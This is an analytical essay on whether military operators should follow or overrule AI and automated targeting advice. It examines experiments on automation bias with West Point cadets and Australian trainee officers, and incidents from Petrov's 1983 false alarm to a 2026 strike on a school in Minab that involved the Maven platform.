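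Other soldiers welcome the help. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* reports that a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex hit what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away. Mex said the hit would probably have been impossible without AI guidance. The clearest case of soldiers correcting a tool is the weather-affected algorithm in Probasco's account of the 18th Airborne Corps.

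None of these accounts describes a case in which an operator rejected a specific AI recommendation and later evidence showed whether the operator was right. Such cases rarely become public because a rightly refused strike, unlike a wrongful one, leaves no victims or visible damage that might prompt an investigation. The published record therefore can't show how often disregarding AI output saves lives or how often it lets a real target escape.

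### When the local view is wrong

The main objection to this defence of disregarding AI output is that the person on the spot may be wrong. An observer may mistake an inflatable decoy at the edge of a wood for a tank when a heat sensor has identified it correctly. An observer may also miss a target. A speaker quoted by Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, said that AI can pick out a target a kilometre away that a person may not see. Feeling certain is little protection against such errors, because people become confident when their evidence is consistent, even if it is weak and all comes from one source.

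Defenders can reply that they want the operator to compare the two sources rather than always trust the local view. The operator would ask what each source detected, when, and how often it is wrong in such conditions. In the decoy case, the observer is right about the object's shape and the sensor is right about its heat, so the operator can identify it by combining the two reports.

Operators who decide in advance which source to trust will lose some correct answers. In the Pentagon's figures, the analyst is right 84% of the time and the software 60%. If there are only two possible answers and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree in about 43 cases out of 100, and the analyst will be right in about 34 of those. Always siding with the analyst is much better than always siding with the software, but it discards about ten correct answers from the software. Operators could recover some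 of them with a date on the record or a second sensor.

Comparing sources takes time, and a crew that runs out of time needs a default. For most strikes, the default comes from the requirement for positive identification, so the crew should hold fire if the conflict leaves real doubt about what the target is. That default doesn't suit an air-defence crew with seconds to respond to a possible incoming missile, because holding fire may get the people they are protecting killed. For such cases, commanders have to decide beforehand which source the crew should follow.

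## What experiments show about following and rejecting AI advice

Commanders who decide beforehand whether a crew should follow the software or its own judgement need to know whether the crew is more likely to accept bad advice or reject good advice. Combat records rarely help, because investigators seldom learn whether a rejected recommendation was right. In an experiment, researchers know the correct answer to every case and can make the advice wrong on purpose. Experiments with officers in training give some support to the view that soldiers don't simply accept software's recommendations. The evidence that soldiers also reject a great deal of good advice is much weaker than the published figures suggest.

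### The West Point aircraft test

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested whether cadets at West Point, a US Army officer academy, could tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. The director of a compulsory course emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey in return for a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points. The cadets learned to tell the aircraft apart by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and immediate feedback, then judged ten more with 10 or 7 seconds for each. The first five of these showed enough to work out the answer. The last five were harder, and sometimes one of the three features was completely hidden.

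After most answers, the cadet received advice and could keep or change the answer. The survey attributed the advice to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The survey randomised which description the cadet saw and whether the advice was right. In about one in nine trials, the cadet received no advice and the first answer was final.

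The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. To match the cadets, they chose people aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets changed their answer to match wrong advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for civilians. Kahn and colleagues count these changes as automation bias, and failures to follow correct advice as algorithm aversion. Rates of algorithm aversion were almost identical, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. Taken at face value, these results mean that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, and that military training reduced only the acceptance of bad advice.

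Cadets also changed their answer more often when the survey described the adviser as well tested (8.5% of trials) than when it did not (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI (6.5%) or a human (6.1%) made little difference. Neither the testing description nor the type of adviser had a significant effect on the young civilians. The article reports overall switching rates of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for civilians in its text, but 14% and 23% in its tables. By either count, cadets switched a little over half as often as civilians.

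### What the aversion figure counts

The study's figures for algorithm aversion may include many cases that don't show it, such as a cadet correctly identifying an aircraft as friendly and keeping her answer after the AI agrees.

The article describes an analysis of cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the percentages appear to cover all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the participant. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the first answer about half the time, however skilled the participant was. With 236 cadets, five easier trials each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice and about 262 contradictions. The percentages for cadets are based on 516 trials. For civilians, the expected number of trials with AI advice is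 1,560 and the reported number is 1,592. This explanation is an inference from the tables, since neither the article nor its supplement separates the trials by first answer.

If this reading of the tables is right, the rates of automation bias are too low, because about half of the trials they include had correct advice, and following it could not have caused an error. When the advice was wrong, cadets made 20 errors in about 258 trials (8%) and civilians made 143 in about 796 (18%). Kahn and colleagues' regression on the wrong-advice trials alone gave similar rates of 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%), which supports this reading.

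The effect on algorithm aversion is larger. The table shows estimates of how often participants rejected a correction they needed. These estimates assume that exactly half of the advice was correct and that participants were as accurate in the easier trials as in practice.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Of these, advice correct (about half) | 258 | 796 |
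| Counted as algorithm aversion | 229 | 718 |
| Participant probably right already (77% and 52%) | 199 | 414 |
| Remaining rejections | 30 | 304 |
| Trials in which the participant needed correcting | 59 | 382 |
| Share of needed corrections rejected | 51% | 80% |

On this estimate, most of the people reported as averse to AI advice were already right, so they had nothing to change. The cadets may also have accepted needed corrections more readily than the civilians, although the published percentages are nearly equal.

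The cadets' 51% is sensitive to the table's assumptions because it depends on a small number of trials. If 15 more of those trials had correct advice than assumed in the table, the figure falls to about 30%, and if 15 fewer did, it rises to about 75%. The same changes move the civilians' figure only between 76% and 83%. Time pressure could also have made people less accurate than in practice. The tables are therefore not enough to establish either that cadets used good advice better than civilians or that the two groups were equally averse. The researchers could settle this by publishing the results broken down by first answer.

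Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer. Their test also excludes errors of omission, because participants who received no advice could not revise their answers.

### Why the cadets resisted wrong advice

The gap in automation bias between cadets and civilians looks real, but its cause is uncertain. Cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. Civilians identified 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers, and a person who is guessing has little reason to keep a first answer. The cadets may have resisted bad advice because they could recognise the wings, regardless of what they had learned about AI. The gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill.

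The cadets and civilians differed in other ways too. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools had become much more common. The civilians came from nine countries, and 57% were women, compared with 28% of the cadets. The cadets also scored higher on knowledge of AI and experience with it. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps, but say they can't prove it. To find out, researchers would have to give the training to some cadets chosen at random and compare their test results with those of the rest.

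The civilians came from a larger survey that Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used to study about 9,000 adults in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, so the two studies are not independent. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between. They compared this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. The results roughly followed this pattern. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25% for people with more, and fell to 16% for those with the most.

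However, measuring switching counts someone who changes a wrong answer after good advice the same as someone who abandons a right answer after bad advice. The curve therefore shows how willing people were to change their minds, but not which group relied on AI the right amount. Only 25 respondents answered both questions about AI fully correctly, so the expert end of the curve is also based on few people.

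Horowitz and Kahn argued that civilians were suitable participants because there was no reason to expect military staff to perform differently on this task. The cadets' much higher practice scores weaken that argument. Even among civilians, those who scored higher in practice switched their answers slightly less often.

### The Australian shooting test

Participants at West Point answered before they saw the advice, but in an experiment at the Australian Defence Force Academy, the AI's label was on the screen while participants decided. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, gives the full account. Eighty-one trainee officers played a gunner operating a remote-controlled weapon from a shelter 500 metres away, with orders to protect a team on foot. They could fire only after positively identifying hostile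 intent, and they were briefed that civilians in the area also carried weapons.

Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and either clicked to shoot or let the clip run out. Half the clips showed a person in civilian or military clothing coming out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. The others showed a man or a woman walking past with a gun or a phone. The researchers added text labels that imitated a commercial product, Athena AI. A third of the clips had correct labels, a third had wrong labels and the rest had none.

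In a test of 54 trainees in August 2024, the labels had no statistically significant effect. The researchers suspected that the clips were too clear for anyone to need a label, so they darkened and blurred the clips and tested another 27 trainees in September. The share of correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels again had no statistically significant effect.

| Share of correct decisions | Correct label | No label | Wrong label |
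|---|---|---|---|
| Clear clips | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred clips | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

The researchers' report gives these percentages as results for the cabin clips alone, but they probably cover both series, because their averages match the totals for all the clips.

In a shorter account of the same experiment, Dobos and colleagues suggest that the briefing, which included a warning that labels could be wrong, partly explains the result. The trainees could also see the person themselves and had 20 seconds to look. Some found the clips too slow to feel urgent. Many reported that they stopped trusting the AI's labels after noticing a mistake.

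The experiment found no significant effect of correct labels, but an experiment of this size could easily have missed a benefit that would matter greatly to a person holding a camera. The researchers used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a correct decision. For the clear cabin clips, the estimated effect of replacing a wrong label with a correct one was 0.00, with a standard error of 0.21. When a person in military clothing is holding a camera and has a wrong label, the trainee's estimated chance of correctly holding fire is 32%. Under the researchers' method of converting the estimates, a correct label leaves this chance at 32%, but given the standard error, it could be anywhere from about 17% to 52%. In the blurred clips, the estimated chance is 20% with a wrong label and could be anywhere from about 9% to 51% with a correct one.

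### Shots at the person with the camera

In the model, when a person in military clothing had a wrong label and held a rifle, trainees had a 94% chance of deciding correctly in the clear clips and an 87% chance in the blurred ones. When the same person held a camera, those chances fell to 32% and 20%. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues attribute the errors to the camera's unusual shape. They chose this camera because soldiers and AI systems will both meet objects they don't recognise.

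In the clear clips, 96.1% of the trainees' decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of their decisions to shoot appear to have been correct. If so, 31% of the shots in those clips, and 37% in the blurred ones, were at someone holding a camera or a phone. The researchers instead present the percentages as how often trainees were right when they should have held fire and when they should have shot, and they see a tendency to hesitate before shooting. That reading conflicts with the model, in which trainees did worst when they should have held fire, and does not fit a design in which half of the clips showed an armed person.

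A trainee who had mistaken the camera for a weapon could have avoided shooting a harmless person by believing the correct label. Most trainees felt they had decided correctly even when they hadn't, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had made a mistake. They were also more confident with the blurred clips than with the clear ones.

When a blurred clip had a wrong label, trainees said in 45.2% of answers that the label had affected their decision negatively, but wrong labels did not measurably reduce the share of correct decisions. People may notice a label and feel distracted by it without changing what they do.

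### Advice that was right half the time

The trainees had no way of knowing which labels to believe. In both experiments the advice was right only half the time, which makes it uninformative when there are two possible answers. An "armed" label would appear as often beside a camera as beside a rifle, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should leave the odds unchanged. A cadet who always adopted the AI's answer would have been right half the time, well below the 77% that cadets achieved.

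The rejections are hard to call algorithm aversion, because the advice was less reliable than the participants' own judgement. Participants who mostly ignored it acted as they would have if they had known how accurate it was.

A similar objection applies to the cadets' response to testing, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It was sensible to give more weight to an adviser described as well tested, but in this experiment that adviser was no more accurate than the other one. The cadets showed that they listen to claims about a system, which is useful only when those claims are true. A supplier's inflated accuracy figure could mislead an officer in the same way.

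Researchers make the advice wrong so often because they need participants to encounter errors. If an AI system errs in one case out of 20, a cadet who judges ten aircraft will probably never see an error, so the researchers can't observe how the cadet handles one. But the high error rate may change the behaviour they want to measure. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The low rates at West Point may therefore understate the risk with a system that has made no errors for a week.

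Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend that future experiments use labels that are right 80% of the time. If that accuracy held for armed and unarmed people alike, the likelihood ratio would be 4. A gunner who was 50% sure an object was a weapon should then become 80% sure if it was labelled a weapon, so ignoring the label would discard useful information.

### What senior officers say they would trust

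Officers who have served for many years may judge AI differently from cadets. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about their trust in AI advice on strategic decisions, such as whether to use force abroad. He used a conjoint experiment, in which people evaluate descriptions whose features vary at random. One officer might read about a precise system under close human control, and another about a less precise system with less control. Comparing many answers lets a researcher estimate how much each feature affects trust.

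Officers trusted AI more when it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise, left people some control and was subject to international oversight. They also tried to balance harm to civilians and soldiers against the mission's success. Differences between ranks were small. Lushenko argues that these results contradict claims that service members defer uncritically to machines. An earlier commentary, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), reported that service members questioned the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against an adversary nearly as strong as the US.

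The survey measures what officers say, but an officer who sincerely distrusts AI may still accept its answer when tired and facing a backlog of cases. In the West Point data, participants' scores on a set of questions about trust in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. A survey about strategic decisions also has no correct answers to compare responses against, so it can't show whether an officer trusts AI too much or too little. It is more useful for finding out which facts about a system officers want to know before they use it.

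### What the studies support together

The studies differ in ways that matter more than the nationality of the participants.

| | West Point cadets | Civilians in nine countries | Australian trainees | US war college officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI's answer appeared | After the first answer | After the first answer | From the start | No advice on a case |
| Could they check it? | Yes, in the easier trials | In principle, but many were close to guessing | Yes, though the camera misled many | No correct answer existed |
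| Time for each case | 10 or 7 seconds | 10 or 7 seconds | About 20 seconds | Not tested |
| Experience | Officer training | General public | Officer training; 4 of 81 reported combat | Senior officers |
| Real consequences | None | None | None | None |
| Outcome | Changed answers | Changed answers | Shooting or holding fire | Stated trust |

The two behavioural experiments with officers in training show that people who can see the evidence often keep their own view when it conflicts with a machine's advice. This counts against the critics' strongest claim, that people approve whatever the software recommends. But the conditions favoured independent judgement. The cadets committed themselves before they saw any advice, whereas an analyst using Maven sees the yellow box first. The trainees saw the label first, but had a warning, a clear task and nothing else to do. Neither group had a queue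 of cases, a superior waiting for an answer or months of experience with a system that was usually right.

Some evidence suggests that people rely more on AI advice when they see less clearly themselves. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder trials. When the clips were blurred, Australian trainees were less likely to say that the labels had no effect. Neither result shows that people relied on the advice too much, since it is often sensible to give advice more weight when you can't see well. But both suggest that results from clear pictures shouldn't be applied to an operator who has only a blurred image or a symbol on a map.

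There is even less evidence that soldiers are generally too sceptical of AI. The West Point figure probably includes people who agreed with the AI, and the Australian labels carried no information. The best evidence that ignoring AI can do harm is that trainees shot at the person with the camera, but this shows only that they didn't follow correct labels, which they couldn't tell apart from the equally common wrong ones.

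Applying these findings to language models would also be risky. The aircraft adviser gave a one-word identification and Athena-style labels are not much longer, so a participant could quickly compare them with the picture. A language model can supply a page of reasons, some of them false, and answer the officer's objections. Checking every claim takes much longer than checking the shape of a wing. The extra detail could help an officer find a mistake, or it could make a wrong recommendation more convincing.

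### An experiment that could settle the question

A better test would use serving operators doing their actual job, with an AI system about as accurate as the real one. Its errors should follow a pattern, such as occurring when records are old or the weather is bad, so that a skilled operator has some chance of anticipating them. In some cases the operator would also receive a fact that the software lacks, such as a patrol report, because access to such facts is the main reason for wanting a person's judgement.

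As in an exercise with planted non-targets, researchers would vary the time available and have some operators work without AI. They would randomly assign the rest to see the AI's answer before or after giving their own. Some would see only a label, and others a language model's written argument for the same answer. Researchers would record whether each recommendation was right and whether the operator rejected it. They would also record the initial answers of operators who answered before seeing the AI's, which would avoid the ambiguity in the West Point figures.

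The main obstacle is the number of cases needed. If operators in one group reject 60% of wrong recommendations and those in another reject 50%, researchers need about 385 wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the AI is wrong in one case out of ten, each group needs about 3,850 cases, or about 39 operators judging 100 cases each. The real number would be higher, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Collecting so many cases in a single survey would be difficult, but an armed force could do it over several exercises.

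## Four incidents in which people followed or rejected a machine

Until an armed force runs such exercises, the closest substitutes are real incidents in which investigators later established what was true and who knew it. In 1983 a Soviet officer rejected a false warning of a US missile attack. In 1988 a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. These three incidents involved older automation, which followed rules written by engineers rather than learning from data. The fourth, the 2026 strike on the school in Minab, involved modern AI.

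In each incident, a person or system had information that pointed to the right answer. The outcome depended largely on whether that information reached the person deciding, and in what form.

### Petrov and the missile warning, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The satellites looked for the hot exhaust of missiles rising from US silos. The computer reported one launch, then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable.

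Petrov could not launch anything himself. His job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was genuine, and he had only a few minutes, because a missile from the United States would arrive in about half an hour. He reported a false alarm. Soviet investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the satellites to give a false warning. The public account rests mainly on interviews with Petrov and the memoirs of his former commander, Yury Votintsev.

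Petrov gave several reasons. He expected a US first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. The satellite system was new, and he knew its weaknesses because, as an engineer, he had helped write its operating instructions. Staff who watched the satellite's picture directly had not seen a missile.

Bayes' rule shows how much such knowledge can matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of an attack that night were 1 to 10,000, that the satellites would always detect an attack, and that they raised a false alarm on one in 1,000 nights without an attack. The alarm multiplies the odds by 1,000, to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. Now suppose that a real first strike would begin with so few missiles one time in 50, while a false alarm would show so few half the time. The small number of missiles then divides the odds by 25, to 1 to 250, a probability of about 0.4%.

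Petrov did no such calculation, and later estimated a roughly 50% chance that the attack was real. He also thought that his colleagues, career soldiers without his engineering education, would have reported an attack. So the outcome depended partly on who was on duty. A different report would not necessarily have started a war, since his superiors could have waited for ground radar to confirm the launches.

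### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. About seven minutes after take-off, the ship fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

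The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and helps the crew direct missiles at them. The Aegis recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor. The aircraft's transponder, which answers radio queries about its identity, was sending a code in Mode III, which civilian flights use. But operators told the captain, William Rogers, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. One operator also reported a code in Mode II, which only military aircraft use. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that this operator had probably picked up a signal from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because he had not adjusted his equipment to follow the airliner.

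The Navy's findings do not fully support Kahn and colleagues' statement that the crew overrode a correct identification. Aegis supplied accurate height, speed and transponder data, but it did not identify the aircraft as civilian. The crew had to work out the identity themselves. Military aircraft can also send Mode III codes, so the code alone did not show that the aircraft was civilian. A sailor looked for the flight in a list of commercial departures and missed it.

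The altitude data should have raised more doubt, but they were awkward to use. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so an operator had to read successive figures off a small display and notice that they were rising. A screen that showed "climbing" would have contradicted what Rogers was hearing.

One officer did tell Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial, and he acknowledged this. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had also judged that the aircraft was not a threat. But Rogers had received several confident reports of an attacking fighter, and the aircraft had not answered his ship's radio warnings. According to the investigation, he decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat.

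Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that no one in the US Navy had been culpably negligent. He thought that stress had contributed and that some of the crew had engaged in "scenario fulfillment", unconsciously distorting the data to fit the attack they expected. Because the crew misreported correct data from the machine, the incident is a warning against always preferring the judgement of the person on the spot.

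### Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, by contrast, a crew acted on a machine's wrong classification. Patriot, a US surface-to-air missile system, sorts radar tracks into types such as aircraft and ballistic missiles by comparing their speed, height and path with stored criteria. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado bomber was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, apparently aimed at the battery. The crew queried the track electronically, got no friendly reply and fired, killing both airmen.

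The crew had about one minute to decide. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the classification criteria were too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles found anywhere in the world, not just those Iraq might have. The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but given them little practice in recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado changed course. The board also thought the Tornado's transponder had probably failed.

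Other parts of the coalition knew that friendly bombers were returning. But the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had to rely on a neighbouring unit to relay information and lacked a wider picture of the airspace. They could legally and technically have held fire, but they saw little on their own screens that gave them reason to.

Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet after the system mistook his aircraft for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a commander had ordered the launchers made ready in preparation. One battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once its launchers were ready. Staff who thought a person still had to approve the shot were only on the loop, meaning the system would fire unless they stopped it, and they had almost no time to do so.

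In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also blamed poor performance by the identification equipment and the lack of a shared air picture. It found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, whereas in 2003 many friendly aircraft were flying. Iraq's air force did not fly. A crew that kept this in mind would have had a general reason to doubt any hostile track, but one minute is little time to weigh that reason against a missile that seems to be heading straight for them.

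### How the Minab site became a target

At Minab, people had years to find the mistake. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that the strike resulted from an accumulation of smaller decisions rather than a single catastrophic one, and that several chances to prevent it were missed. They spoke anonymously and said they could share only some of what they knew.

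Years earlier, US intelligence had correctly identified the site as part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images suggest that builders had finished the walls and entrances separating the school from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Some US analysts noticed the changes, and one recorded them in 2019 in the system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. For at least six years, nobody in the military moved the observation to the main database, and the site kept its old classification.

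In the last days of February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. Planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guard's naval division was high on Central Command's list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other potential targets, and it was among the recommended targets for the first day.

That does not mean that AI chose the school, because Maven holds analysts' work as well as model output, and Bloomberg's sources do not separate the two. The site also had to go through a review, which under US doctrine has traditionally involved imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. But people and software were working from the same wrong record, so their agreement would have added little evidence that the building was military.

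In earlier wars, staff needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how they fitted the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes, according to people involved in the inquiry. The extra hours would have revealed the school only if someone had used them to look at a recent image or search for the site online, rather than to match the old record to the operation's aims.

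The short timetable probably did more damage at the final review, in the last day or two before the attack, when the order for more than 1,000 strikes left reviewers the least time.

### The review that did not happen

Central Command had a civilian harm mitigation team. Such teams map a target's surroundings, assess who is likely to be there and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had reduced the team from ten people to one. The team did not review the Minab site, and officials told Bloomberg this was partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory.

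A fully staffed team could not have examined every target in the final days. At half an hour per target, 1,000 targets would have taken ten people more than six working days, and one person about 62. The team could have started with buildings near homes or public services, and a former military site with a football pitch might have stood out. It is unclear from Bloomberg's report whether this would have been enough.

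Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that current and former officials thought the wider programme, which the administration ended in 2025, would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. That is plausible as a judgement about many strikes, but it doesn't establish that a reviewer would have caught this one.

### What staff expected Maven to catch

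Some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI, the officials said, and expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target. It is not clear why they expected this. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence so far shows its software caused the mistake at Minab.

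Palantir's denial and the officials' account could both be true, because software can meet its contract while its users depend on it for something the contract doesn't require. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts said that the government keeps primary responsibility for data quality, but that users of such tools commonly develop working assumptions that differ from the contract.

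A wrong assumption of this kind leads people to underestimate the danger when the screen shows no warning. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 target records are badly out of date. If the software flags 90% of them, two remain among the targets without a warning. If it makes no such check, all 20 remain. An officer who wrongly assumes the check exists will therefore think the danger is about a tenth of what it is, and may reasonably spend the available time on something else. More confidence in their own judgement would not have helped staff in that position, because nothing on the screen conflicted with it.

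CNN's sources described warnings about old Iranian records, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether those warnings covered Minab. If they did, the failure lay in the decision to ignore them rather than in a missing alert.

After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. They look for facts that would disqualify the target and for errors that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools had caught some anomalies, but didn't say how many. Without knowing how many bad records the tools missed, or how many good ones they flagged, an officer can't tell how far to trust a check that finds no problems.

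The tools bring the software closer to doing what staff had assumed it did, and their existence suggests that a check was technically possible before the war. But they can compare only the sources they have access to. They would still miss an observation like the analyst's 2019 note if it were stored in a system they couldn't read, unless they found the same change in newer imagery.

### The UN mission's findings

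On 17 September 2026, the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which reports to the UN Human Rights Council, said it had reasonable grounds to believe that US forces struck the school and that the strike was a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. According to the Hindustan Times, the mission's report is not binding but adds to evidence that international courts could use.

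The mission found that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian, with no sign of military use, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission called the attack indiscriminate. It considered the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target worse than negligence, because the US aimed at the building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian.

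The mission also reported that the US had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, while Bloomberg's sources stressed the building's old classification. Correcting the database would have removed a supposed Guard facility from the list, but it might not have stopped a strike aimed at the commander. To prevent that, staff would have needed to confirm his location with a second source and check who else would be inside on a Saturday morning, when Iranian schools are open. The two accounts can also fit together, because an officer who believes that a building belongs to the Guard will more readily believe a report that a Guard commander is inside.

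An analyst knew that the site had changed, but the officers who approved the strike may not have, which complicates the finding of recklessness. It can make sense to hold a state responsible for failing to connect what its staff knew, but an individual officer's criminal guilt depends much more on what that officer knew. Whether anyone is culpable could therefore depend on what warnings appeared and who saw them, which is still unresolved.

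US officials have said that their forces follow the law of armed conflict, and President Trump said in June that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose. That does not answer the mission's claim of recklessness, which doesn't require an intention to hit civilians. The mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, according to Shalev's newsletter article *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission's conclusions about what US planners knew are therefore less secure than those about the building.

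### How many people died

Early counts were higher than later ones. In March, the International Commission of Jurists (2026), a human rights organisation, told the Human Rights Council that the strike had killed at least 175 people. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reported that Iranian officials were then giving figures between 168 and 180. It also quoted an Iranian-American journalist who said that nobody outside the government had confirmed them.

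| Source of the count | Total killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
| International Commission of Jurists, March | At least 175 | "Mainly girls"; no number |
| Iranian officials, March | 168 to 180 | Mostly girls aged 7 to 12; no number |
| Minab's prosecutor, cited by Shalev | 156 | 120 schoolchildren |
| Independent investigators, cited by Shalev | 157 | 123 |
| Bloomberg, September | More than 150 | At least 123 |
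| UN mission, September | More than 150 | About 120 |

The mission's figures come from its statement as quoted in Daily Sabah's *UN investigators find evidence of likely US war crimes in Iran*. The later sources agree closely, though they may share some records. The groups that Shalev lists for the prosecutor's count add up to 155, one fewer than his total.

### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by mid-October 2026. When Hegseth announced it in March, he promised to share the truth once investigators had found it. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. According to The Straits Times, Hegseth's advisers plan to withhold it until at least after the US midterm elections in November, while the Pentagon says the investigation is continuing.

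Congress may compel the Pentagon to release the final report. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The 30 days would not start while the Pentagon describes the work as unfinished, and giving the report to the committee would not make it public. The Senate's draft also seeks to compel the report's release, and negotiators have not yet agreed on a final text.

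A photo caption published by Fox News mentions two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart. If that interval is right, planners could in principle have received a picture of the first impact before the second missile arrived. The Pentagon should know whether anyone looked, and the report could answer questions like this.

### Where the reason to doubt was

The right to overrule a machine is useful only to someone with a reason to doubt the machine. The four incidents differ mainly in where that reason for doubt could be found.

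| | Petrov, 1983 | Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Older automation | Older automation | Older automation | Modern AI within a larger platform |
| Output | Five missile launches, rated highly reliable | Accurate data on a climbing aircraft | "Anti-radiation missile" | Former base among the recommended targets |
| Decisive context | A real attack would be larger; the system was new | The aircraft was climbing in a civilian corridor | Friendly bombers were returning | The building was now a school |
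| Who or what held it | Petrov himself | The ship's own system; partly other officers | The wider air-control network | Some analysts; anyone who saw the school |
| Time to decide | A few minutes | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | About 1 minute | Years for the record, days for the final list |
| Decision | Rejected the warning | Fired, against the data | Accepted the classification and fired | Approved the strike |

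Time alone does not explain the results. Petrov judged correctly within a few minutes, while the people responsible for the Minab record got it wrong despite having years. Petrov already had the relevant knowledge, and his job was to say whether he believed the alarm.

In the other cases, the context did not reach the people who needed it, for different reasons. On the Vincennes, the crew had it but misread it and passed on the misreading. The Patriot crew lacked the equipment to receive it. At Minab, the analyst could not have known in 2019 which commander would need the note in 2026, so the note could have reached that commander only if it had been attached to the record the commander's staff would use. A culture in which officers speak up would help with the problem on the Vincennes but do almost nothing about the one at Minab.

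Suppose that for each of 100 bad targets, somebody in the organisation knows what is wrong, but the knowledge reaches the approver in only ten cases. If informed approvers stop the strike nine times out of ten, the force avoids nine bad strikes. Training every informed approver to refuse would raise that to ten. Getting the knowledge to the approver in half of the cases would raise it to 45, even if informed approvers still stopped only nine strikes in ten.

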